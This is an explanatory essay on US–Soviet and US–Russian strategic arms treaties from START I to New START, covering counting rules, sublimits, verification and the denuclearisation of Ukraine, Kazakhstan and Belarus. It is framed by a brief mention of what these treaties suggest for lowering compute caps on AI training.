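# Strategic nuclear reductions from START I to New START, and what they suggest for lowering compute caps

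## Strategic weapons and how treaties count them

Strategic nuclear arms control agreements limited the nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could fire at each other's homeland. The two governments lowered the limits in steps. They signed START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) in 1991, the Moscow Treaty (also called SORT, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty) in 2002, and New START in 2010. START II never took effect. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

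Analysts still disagree about whether these treaties caused the cuts or mostly recorded cuts that were coming anyway, and the answer now matters for proposals to cap compute. A compute cap would legally limit the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the AI chips that anyone may hold or run. Some of its designers want the cap to fall over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. They look to START because it is one of the few cases in which rival powers agreed to lower a limit on a strategic technology and then checked each other's numbers.

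### The weapons

The treaties apply to "strategic offensive arms", which neither START I nor New START defines. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary the American government prepared for the Senate, "strategic" generally means of intercontinental range, and "offensive" excludes missile defences.

In practice the phrase covers three kinds of weapon. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, kept in an underground silo or on a truck or railcar. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is carried in a tube on a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres, or one that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which are winged missiles released far from the target. These distances come from START I's annex of definitions, the U.S.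 State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. The annex has more than 120 entries, which suggests that the negotiators expected undefined terms to cause disputes. Each ICBM, SLBM or heavy bomber is one delivery vehicle, however many warheads it carries.

The number of warheads per missile varies widely. From about 1970 both sides fitted missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), payloads of several warheads, each aimed at its own target. A reentry vehicle is the shell that brings one warhead down through the atmosphere. According to data the two sides exchanged for START I, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1991), the United States had 450 Minuteman II missiles with one warhead each and 50 Peacekeeper missiles with ten each in September 1990. The Peacekeepers therefore counted for 500 warheads, 50 more than all the Minuteman IIs.

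The number of delivery vehicles a country has is a poor guide to its number of warheads, and a treaty that limits one may let the other grow. Delivery vehicles are also easier for a rival to see. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but it can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. A crew can also take warheads off a deployed missile (download it) and put them back later (upload it) without visibly changing the missile.

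Treaties also separate deployed weapons from non-deployed ones. Roughly, a deployed missile is one in its launcher, and a non-deployed missile is one in storage, in repair or in transit. Under START I, an ICBM silo still counted as holding a missile after the missile was removed. Under New START, removing the missile makes both it and the silo non-deployed, and the owner must notify the other side within five days. A looser definition of "deployed" makes it easier to keep spare launchers for breakout, a quick return to higher numbers. The negotiators of New START therefore added a separate limit that covers deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers together.

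### Ceilings, sublimits and counting rules

A ceiling is the most weapons in a given category that a treaty allows each side, and a sublimit is a lower ceiling within it on a particular kind of weapon. START I set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads. Its sublimits, as reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, included one of 1,540 warheads on "heavy" ICBMs, those above a certain launch weight or lifting power. This sublimit applied to both sides, but only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet it. In 1990 the United States had no heavy ICBMs, while the Soviet Union had 308 of the type that NATO called the SS-18, with ten warheads each. The sublimit was exactly half of those 3,080 warheads. When a treaty has few or no sublimits, each side has "freedom to mix", which means it can choose its own combination of weapons under the overall ceiling.

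A ceiling on warheads also needs a counting rule, which sets how many warheads each missile or bomber is counted as carrying. The total under that rule is the number of accountable warheads, which can differ greatly from the actual number.

An imaginary American force has ten Trident II submarine missiles, each carrying four warheads, and five B-52 bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The bombers are empty, and their weapons are stored in a bunker near the runway. Everyone would agree that this force has 15 delivery vehicles.

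START I counted by attribution, a fixed number for each type. A Trident II counted as eight warheads, whatever was under the nose cone, and an American bomber of this kind counted as ten (for the first 150 of them). The force has

10 × 8 + 5 × 10 = 130 accountable warheads.

An inspector who opened every nose cone and every bomb bay would count the warheads really aboard, and would find

10 × 4 + 5 × 0 = 40.

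New START used a hybrid: the real number for missiles and a flat one for each bomber. By that rule the force has

10 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 45.

If ground crews then load ten cruise missiles onto each bomber, the inspector's count rises from 40 to 90, while the START I total stays at 130 and the New START total at 45.

Each of these counting rules had a reason. Attribution overstates a force whose missiles carry less than their assigned load, but it means inspectors don't have to establish the load of every missile. Counting the weapons actually aboard is more accurate for missiles but nearly useless for bombers, since neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* defends the flat rule for bombers on the grounds that the method used for missiles would have given every bomber a count of zero. It also argues that bombers deserve a discount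 because they are too slow for a surprise first strike. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the bomber rule "fake" because it leaves room for many more weapons than the ceiling appears to allow.

The gap between treaty counts and actual weapons is large in real forces too. In July 2009 a Russian official said his country had 3,906 warheads on 811 launchers under START counting rules. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), an independent website that tracks the arsenal, put the actual figures that month at 2,822 warheads, 28 percent fewer, and 631 launchers. Even these lower figures overstated the usable force, because they included submarines that were in overhaul and could not fire.

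SORT had no counting rule. Its text, printed as the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2002), fills about two pages and leaves "strategic nuclear warheads" undefined. Each side used its own method. The United States counted only what it called operationally deployed warheads, which left out hundreds of warheads stored at the missiles' own bases, as the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* (2009) explained. The same article estimated that the United States, having met a limit of 2,200, still had about 9,400 warheads in total. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, reported that Russia disputed the American reading of the treaty.

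### From SALT to New START

The two countries had limited their strategic forces before START I but had hardly reduced them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers at about existing levels, and a second treaty in 1979 that would have allowed each side 2,250 delivery vehicles. American forces were already below the SALT II limits and, as the Arms Control Association points out, could have grown under them. SALT II never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still promised to respect its terms, but President Reagan dropped that promise in 1986. Meanwhile, the number of warheads multiplied; the United States had about as many long-range missiles in 1990 (1,672) as in the late 1960s (1,710), but by 1990 those missiles were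 counted as carrying 8,210 warheads.

START I was the first treaty to require deep cuts in strategic forces. Its ceilings required the United States to cut its delivery vehicles by 29 percent and its accountable warheads by 43 percent from September 1990 levels. The Soviet Union had to cut its own by 36 and 42 percent.

START II, whose full title also begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, never entered into force. It would have lowered the warhead ceiling twice more and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The table compares its ceilings with those of the three treaties that did enter into force. The deadline is the date by which each side had to be at or below the ceiling.

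| Treaty | Signed | In force | Warhead ceiling | Delivery-vehicle ceiling | Deadline | How warheads count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 6,000 | 1,600 deployed | 5 December 2001 | Fixed number per type |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | 4,250, then 3,500 | None of its own | For 3,500: 1 January 2003, later moved to 31 December 2007 | Mostly a fixed number per type |
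| SORT | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 to 5 February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 | None | 31 December 2012 | Each side's own method |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 1,550 | 700 deployed; 800 deployed and non-deployed | 5 February 2018 | Real number on missiles; one per bomber |

START I's limit of 6,000 warheads and New START's limit of 1,550 are totals of different things. The U.S. State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010), a fact sheet from April of that year, described the new limit as 74 percent below START I's. The arithmetic is correct, but part of that decrease comes from the change in counting rules. The imaginary force of ten missiles and five bombers counts as 130 warheads under START I's rules and 45 under New START's, a drop of 65 percent with no warheads removed. That example was built to make the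 effect large, and the limits alone don't show how much of the 74 percent comes from the change in rules.

The drop in the delivery-vehicle column, from 1,600 to 700 (56 percent), is closer to a like-for-like comparison because both START I and New START count a missile as one missile. The comparison is still not exact, because START I counted an empty silo as deployed and New START counts it as non-deployed.

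### Three forms of ratchet

A ratchet, in this setting, is a series of ceilings, each lower than the last, that the parties do not intend to reverse. There are at least three ways to build one, and they differ in when the parties must consent.

One way to lower limits is to schedule falling ceilings within a single treaty, as START I did. Its warhead ceiling was 9,150 three years after entry into force, 7,950 after five years and 6,000 after seven. Each limit applied from its deadline "and thereafter", so a side that had come down to a ceiling could not go back above it while the treaty lasted. The parties consent once, at the start, and the later steps need no new vote. The drawback is that negotiators must choose the last number years before it applies, based on what they know at signing.

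Another is a series of treaties, each with a lower ceiling than the one before, which is how the two countries got from START I to New START. Negotiators can take account of new circumstances each time, but they also need a new bargain and ratification in both capitals, and either can fail, as START II did. Amending an existing treaty doesn't necessarily avoid these steps. Under New START (formally a *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), an agreed amendment had to go through the same procedure as the treaty itself. If the last treaty in a series expires before the next is ready, no limit remains in force.

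The remaining form is a standing body with the power to lower the ceiling. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a working example from outside arms control. Its parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the new schedule binds all of them without fresh ratification. The United States and Russia never created a body with this power for strategic arms. START I, SORT and New START each had a joint commission. New START's, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, handled questions about carrying out the treaty, such as how to treat a new kind of weapon, but it could not lower the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads.

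## START I: sublimits, counting rules and three deadlines

### From Eureka to Moscow

President Reagan announced the talks that led to START I in a speech at Eureka College, Illinois, on 9 May 1982. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume of Reagan-era START documents, his administration had recast the SALT talks the summer before, replacing "limitation" in the name with "reduction".

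Five days after the speech, Reagan signed a directive that set the goal of the talks. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's meetings quotes the directive as saying that the United States would seek reductions in the "most destabilizing nuclear systems, ballistic missiles, and especially ICBMs".

ICBMs that carry many warheads would give each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 enemy silos. If each silo's missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses 200 warheads to destroy 100. If each missile carries ten, the same 200 warheads destroy 1,000. Each side would also know that the other could gain by firing first. An analysis of START II published by the Federation of American Scientists called land-based missiles with MIRVs the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapon for this reason.

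This view of stability suited the United States, which had more of its warheads on bombers. In September 1990 ballistic missiles carried 92 percent of the Soviet Union's accountable warheads and 78 percent of America's.

Wrenn (1982) reported in *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)* that the talks opened on 29 June 1982. They continued in Geneva until November 1983, when the Soviet Union broke them off because the United States had begun deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They resumed in March 1985, with strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles and missile defence to be discussed in parallel. *START I*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, credits this formula to the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko.

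Missile defence was the hardest of these subjects. In 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. A country that expects its rival to build a shield has a reason to keep more missiles, so that some get through. The Soviet Union therefore refused to cut its missiles unless the United States promised not to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted such defences. NTI reports that Reagan's meeting with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in 1986 gave the talks a significant boost. The dispute over missile defence nevertheless continued after the summit.

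The Soviet side gave up its condition in September 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze visited Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The State Department's *Preface* to its next volume, on 1989 to 1991, treats this as a key moment in the negotiation. Moscow was probably giving up less than it would have in 1986. START I let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, so Moscow could still leave if the United States built a shield. The shield was also becoming less likely. In February 1990 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner warned President George H. W. Bush that Congress would not keep funding SDI, or several new missiles and bombers, without a major breakthrough in arms control. Their warning came five months after Jackson Hole, so it can't have caused the concession, but SDI had probably been losing support in Congress for some time.

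Soviet governments had long regarded foreign inspectors as licensed spies, but their resistance to inspection gave way earlier, in a different negotiation. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles and required each country to admit the other's inspectors while it did so. The treaty also brought American monitors to a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. It is hard to tell how much Gorbachev accepted inspection because of his own politics and how much as a concession to get American missiles out of Europe. Either way, the START negotiators no longer had to establish the principle of inspection and could argue about the many details.

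The two sides moved some disputes out of the treaty. Washington refused to count its aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Moscow would not count the Backfire, a bomber whose range the two sides disputed, but declared that it would deploy no more than 300 with the air force and 200 with the navy. Each side would declare its plans for nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines every year and stay under 880. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), a fact sheet from the week the treaty was signed, describes these declarations as "politically binding", which means that breaking one would not have broken the treaty.

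In 1991, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his team to work quickly toward an agreement before the summer summit in Moscow. The negotiators finished on 29 July, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty two days later. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994.

### Article II and the fears behind it

Article II of the treaty addressed specific concerns through several sublimits within the overall ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 accountable warheads, and through a separate limit on throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry towards its targets.

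No more than 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads could be on ballistic missiles, a sublimit that put the 1982 directive into numbers. A side that wanted its full 6,000 had to put the other 1,100 on bombers, which take hours to arrive and which commanders can recall.

The sublimits of 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on them restricted the Soviet SS-18. In 1990 the United States had about 1,000 ICBM silos. The SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads, enough to attack every silo with two and have more than 1,000 left. With 1,540 warheads, they could have attacked 770 silos in the same way. That was a smaller but still serious threat, and the calculation excludes all other Soviet missiles.

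The Soviet Union had to halve its SS-18 force by destroying launchers. In letters that both governments treated as legally binding, it undertook to eliminate at least 22 launchers a year until 154 remained, a rate that would remove the required 154 in seven years. It could not convert the silos to another use instead. Article V of the treaty closed most of the other ways around the sublimit. Neither side could develop a new heavy ICBM, make an existing one more powerful, put one on a mobile launcher, or lower the number of warheads it counted as carrying. Without that last ban, Moscow could have met the warhead sublimit by lowering the count for each missile, while keeping large missiles with room for more warheads.

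Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't reliably count mobile launchers that drive through forests or travel by rail, so a country might build more of these than it admits to. But mobile missiles are also hard to target in a first strike, so by the logic of 1982 a mobile missile with a single warhead is stabilizing. Bush proposed in March 1990 that the two sides consider eliminating mobile missiles with MIRVs. The treaty kept them legal and allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs of all kinds. Neither side exceeded that limit at signature, so it capped growth without forcing any cuts.

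START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons. This addressed the fear of breakout, because a missile with spare lifting power can take extra warheads later. In 1990 the Soviet total was 6,626 tons and the American total was 2,361, so the Soviet Union had to cut its throw-weight by 46 percent, while the United States could have increased its own by half.

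The limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight constrained only the Soviet Union in practice. In return, Moscow got a deep cut in American accountable warheads, kept its mobile missiles, and obtained some restraints on American cruise missiles, most of them weak.

### Counting missiles and bombers

At a Washington summit in December 1987, the two sides agreed how many warheads each existing missile would count as carrying. They later wrote these numbers into the treaty's database with one change, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

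A missile developed after the treaty was signed had no agreed warhead number, so the negotiators needed a rule that its owner couldn't exploit. They chose the largest number of reentry vehicles released in any flight test. If a missile performed the procedure for releasing a warhead without one aboard, that counted as a release.

A cautious owner could still test a big missile with two warheads and later load it with eight. The "40 percent rule" set a floor against this. Take 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divide by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and round down. The commentary's example is a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100:

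0.4 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, which rounds down to 4.

That missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner has only tested it with one. Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles, so 50 percent would have been more realistic than 40, but the Soviet Union insisted on the lower figure because some of its designs were less efficient.

Each side could also lower the count on existing missiles by taking warheads off, up to a total of 1,250. The risk was that crews would put the warheads back. If a side removed more than two from a missile, it therefore had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. This sounds stricter than it was. The negotiators never defined the platform, each country decided for itself what to destroy, and nobody inspected the destruction. A further rule made downloading costly in a more reliable way: after downloading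 most types of ICBM, a country could not give any new ICBM more warheads than the downloaded one had. (The same went for submarine missiles.)

The discount for bombers could be very large. A hypothetical American force has 170 B-52s equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, with room for 20 each, and 90 bombers that carry only bombs and short-range missiles, 16 per aircraft.

- The first 150 cruise-missile bombers count as ten warheads each: 150 × 10 = 1,500.
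- The other 20 count at their full load: 20 × 20 = 400.
- The remaining 90 bombers count as one each: 90 × 1 = 90.

The force has 1,990 accountable warheads. Fully loaded, it could carry 170 × 20 + 90 × 16 = 4,840 weapons, so the treaty count leaves out nearly three-fifths of them.

The jump from ten to 20 at the 151st bomber was a concession to Moscow, which complained that the basic rule undercounted American cruise missiles. It gave the United States a strong reason to stop at 150. If the air force in the example re-equipped its last 20 B-52s for bombs only, their count would fall from 400 to 20, and the treaty would then forbid converting them back. The Soviet Union had a similar discount, under which 180 bombers counted as eight warheads each but could carry up to 16. According to the American commentary, the two discounts were nearly equal, leaving up to 1,500 American cruise missiles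 and up to 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted, not including bombs.

### Three deadlines

The table sets START I's intermediate and final ceilings beside the forces that the two sides declared for September 1990.

| Category | US, 1990 | USSR, 1990 | After 36 months (5 December 1997) | After 60 months (5 December 1999) | After 84 months (5 December 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
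| Accountable warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | No ceiling | No ceiling | 154 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 0 | 3,080 | No ceiling | No ceiling | 1,540 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | Under 1,100 | Under 1,100 | No ceiling | No ceiling | 1,100 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | No ceiling | No ceiling | 3,600 |

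The gaps in the table matter less than they seem to. Mobile missiles were already under their final limit. The promise to eliminate 22 heavy ICBM launchers a year set a yearly deadline for the SS-18s in practice, and would have cut them to 242 by the end of 1997 and 198 by the end of 1999. Throw-weight had no intermediate limit, but half the heaviest missiles were due to be eliminated.

Without the intermediate ceilings, each government would have had a good reason to put off its cuts until 2001. A country that cuts early is worse off if its rival never cuts, so both may wait, leaving much of the work for the last year, when missing the deadline is easier to excuse. The 1997 ceiling limited how much each side risked in the first step. Measured from the 1990 figures, it required the United States to give up 1,413 accountable warheads and the Soviet Union 1,121, out of more than 10,000 each.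 Each could then see whether the other had made its cuts while still holding most of its own force, and could respond if the other had not.

The ceilings were also the same for both sides, so if the treaty had collapsed after the second deadline, neither side would have been left far below the other because it had made its cuts faster.

The schedule did allow a fair amount of delay. The warhead ceiling fell by 1,200 between 1997 and 1999, then by 1,950 over the next two years, which was more than 40 percent of either side's total reduction. The first phase required almost no cut in American missile warheads, only 160 from the 1990 figure of 8,210. A government that wanted to keep its options open could have complied fully until December 1999 and still had the largest cut left to make.

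On 5 December 2001, the last deadline, both governments announced that they had met the treaty's requirements. According to NTI, Russia declared 1,136 delivery vehicles, well under the limit, and 5,518 warheads, somewhat under the warhead limit.

### Checking the numbers

A schedule like this depends on each side being able to see what the other has done. START I devotes far more text to verification than to its ceilings, and most of its verification rules build on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that each country already had. Both sides promised not to interfere with these systems or hide weapons from them.

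The two sides also agreed to make some weapons visible to each other's satellites on request. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to bring its mobile launchers or bombers at chosen sites into the open within 12 hours. For truck-mounted missiles, the owner had to park the launchers beside their garages or halfway out of them, and leave the garage roofs open until 18 hours after the request. Each request could cover at most a tenth of the truck-mounted force, so it worked as a spot check. To make the launchers easier to find, the treaty confined them in normal times to fenced-off areas of up to five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each.

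Each government could check its satellite images against the other's declared inventory. Every six months, the two exchanged site diagrams and data on the number, location and technical characteristics of their weapons. Between exchanges, each notified the other of changes through permanently staffed communication centres, which had to acknowledge a message within an hour. Such an inventory makes cheating riskier even at sites inspectors don't visit, because a single missile seen in the wrong place contradicts a signed declaration.

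Inspectors checked the inventory on site. The treaty provided for nine kinds of inspection and three kinds of exhibition, at which the owner displayed a weapon so that the other side could measure it or learn to distinguish between versions. Baseline inspections checked the first declaration. Three American teams of ten people began these in March 1995 and visited 71 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over 120 days. Data update inspections checked later declarations, and other visits covered new sites, closed sites, sites that had supposedly stopped handling missiles, and the conversion or elimination of weapons. After mobile missiles left their base for an exercise, inspectors could go there and count those that had returned.

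Reentry vehicle inspections let inspectors look at the front of a deployed missile and confirm that it held no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. A missile that counted as eight warheads but carried four therefore passed, and its owner didn't have to explain the difference.

Inspectors could use "suspect-site" inspections only to look for the secret assembly of mobile ICBMs. Fear of secret assembly also explains the most intrusive part of the package, continuous monitoring at the plants that assembled these missiles. American monitors could watch the gates and perimeter at Votkinsk, which made the SS-25, and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which made the SS-24. Soviet monitors could do the same at Promontory, Utah, where a contractor built a stage of the Peacekeeper. The Peacekeeper had never flown from a mobile launcher, and the treaty classed it as mobile only for reciprocity. Reciprocity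 ended when production at Promontory stopped in April 2000, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009. Every mobile ICBM also carried a unique identifier, so that an inspector who found one in the field could match it to the records.

The counting rules depended on how many reentry vehicles a missile had released in tests and how much it could lift. Telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight, helps to establish both. Each side agreed to broadcast all its telemetry without encryption or jamming, and to hand over the tapes afterwards with the data needed to interpret them. Each could still keep its measurements private on up to 11 test flights a year.

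Over the seven years of reductions, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243, or roughly 83 a year combined. The two sides discussed any dispute over the findings in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where neither could outvote the other.

Either side could also lawfully suspend inspections, most notifications and its own eliminations by declaring an "operational dispersal", meaning that it was sending its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases. The treaty put no limit on how long a dispersal could last. The negotiators presumably had in mind a severe crisis, when neither side would be willing to reveal where its missiles were, but the provision made the checks weakest when cheating would be most dangerous.

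NTI judges that the warhead and launcher limits went out of date quickly, while the verification rules stayed useful until the treaty's last days. It also calls START I excessively complicated, cumbersome and expensive to continue. Both judgements seem right, and they are connected, because much of the cost came from checking sublimits and type-by-type counting rules that a simpler treaty would not have had.

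## The Soviet successor states and the money for dismantling

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after Gorbachev signed START I, and its long-range nuclear forces ended up in four countries. Russia had most of them, but more than 3,000 warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose new governments had not negotiated or signed the treaty. START I's deadlines ran from its entry into force, so they would not apply until the United States and the four successor states had agreed on each country's obligations.

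The missile and bomber numbers in the table below come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011). Pifer, an American diplomat, worked on the negotiations with Ukraine that he describes, and he considers them a success. The warhead estimates come from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. The last column shows when each state joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

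| State | Missiles | Bombers | Strategic warheads, 1991 (estimate) | Ratified START I | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 (six warheads each) and 46 SS-24 (ten each) | 44 | 1,900 | 3 February 1994 | 5 December 1994 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 (up to ten each) | 40 | 1,410 | 2 July 1992 | 14 February 1994 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 (one each) | 0 | 100 | 4 February 1993 | 22 July 1993 |

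Ukraine had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

### The Lisbon Protocol

Some officials in the Bush administration thought an independent Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons as a hedge against a resurgent Russia. But Secretary of State James Baker wanted only one nuclear power to come out of the Soviet Union, and according to Pifer, nobody in the government challenged him.

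In January 1992 the State Department offered the four governments two options. The United States could sign a protocol with Russia alone and leave Russia to make arrangements with the other three, or all five countries could sign. Russia preferred the first option and the other three wanted the second. The United States gave Russia some time to make its preferred arrangement work, but by April had concluded that the first option wouldn't work.

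The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992. Under the text reproduced in the US State Department's *Lisbon Protocol*, the four successor states together took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START I. Article V committed Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time", but set no deadline. In separate letters to President Bush, the leaders of these three states promised to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory within START I's seven-year reduction period.

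Two other provisions caused trouble later. Article II left the four successors to agree among themselves how to meet the treaty's limits and who would pay. They shared one ceiling of 6,000 accountable warheads, and the protocol had no rule for dividing it. Under Article VI, START I would enter into force only when all five parties had exchanged their ratification documents, so any one of them could hold up the treaty. When Russia's parliament ratified START I in November 1992, it added the condition that Russia would not exchange documents until the other three successors had joined the NPT.

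Belarus and Kazakhstan caused few difficulties. Russia and Kazakhstan agreed to remove all 104 SS-18s from Kazakhstan. This suited Russia well, because Kazakhstan's silos would account for two-thirds of the 154 SS-18 launchers that the successor states had to destroy.

### Ukraine's terms

Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would accept no nuclear weapons, largely because of the Chernobyl disaster four years earlier. After independence, some deputies and officials reconsidered. Senior officers of the missile army based in Ukraine spent a day with officials from the foreign and defence ministries working out what keeping an arsenal would involve. Warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and no source of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Keeping the arsenal would cost at least billions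 of dollars. The government never publicised this review, perhaps because this would have weakened its bargaining position.

In return for giving up the nuclear weapons, Ukrainian officials asked for protection of the country's borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and money to destroy the missiles and silos. They also wanted proof that Russia would dismantle the warheads instead of reusing them.

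In September 1993, Presidents Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine and Boris Yeltsin of Russia met at Massandra, in Crimea, and reached a deal that collapsed almost at once. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I, and Russia would compensate it for the uranium with reactor fuel. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little, and the two governments quarrelled over whether a Ukrainian adviser had crossed out the word "all" before or after they had settled the text.

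Ukraine's parliament ratified START I on 18 November 1993 with 13 reservations (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993). It declared the warheads Ukrainian state property and refused to be bound by Article V of the Lisbon Protocol. It would let the government exchange ratification documents only after other countries provided security guarantees, compensation and enough money for dismantling, among other conditions. It also required Ukraine to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads.

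Those were START I's percentage cuts for the Soviet Union as a whole. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that under them Ukraine would eliminate 63 of its 176 missiles and 520 of its 1,240 missile warheads. There was some basis for reading Article II this way, because four states that share a ceiling might well each cut by the same proportion. But this reading contradicted Article V and Kravchuk's letter, which both committed Ukraine to give up everything.

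In a statement that Vorontsov (1993) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 26 November 1993*, the Russian government called the reservations unacceptable. It also warned that Russia could no longer service the weapons in Ukraine, since maintaining another country's nuclear arms would violate the NPT. The threat was serious because Russian plants maintained the SS-19s.

### The Trilateral Statement and the road to Budapest

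The United States had left most of the bargaining to Russia and Ukraine, but it took a direct part after Massandra. On the evening of 12 January 1994, Kravchuk wavered over the Trilateral Statement, and Clinton told him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. The next evening Clinton had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the terms. The three presidents signed the statement in Moscow on 14 January.

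Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian representatives would watch them being dismantled. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia wanted to deliver first, so they scheduled the exchange of warheads for reactor fuel in parallel steps, much like START I's intermediate ceilings. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry couldn't afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million.

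The three presidents put the most awkward terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want the Rada to see. Yeltsin promised compensation for the shorter-range nuclear weapons that Russia had removed in 1992. He wanted to keep this promise private because other former Soviet republics might ask for the same. The two governments later agreed that Russia would write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt as compensation.

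The Rada ratified again on 3 February 1994, by 260 votes to 3. Its resolution, which the United Nations circulated, cited the results of the Moscow meeting and withdrew the reservation to Article V. Joining the NPT needed a separate vote, held on 16 November under a new president, Leonid Kuchma. The Rada approved by 301 to 8 but described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons, and Moscow would not accept that wording. American officials suggested that Kuchma hand over the document with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. Negotiators agreed on the note's wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994, at which Ukraine joined the NPT and START I entered into force.

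The transfers went more smoothly than the negotiations had. The last two trains of warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the secret deadline. Belarus completed its withdrawal that November, according to its foreign ministry's *Nuclear Disarmament, WMD Non-proliferation and Export Control*. NTI dates the destruction of Ukraine's last SS-24 silo to 30 October 2001, five weeks before START I's final deadline.

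### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

At the same ceremony, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three reaffirmed commitments to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also reaffirmed that they would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. They committed to seek UN Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. All four countries agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

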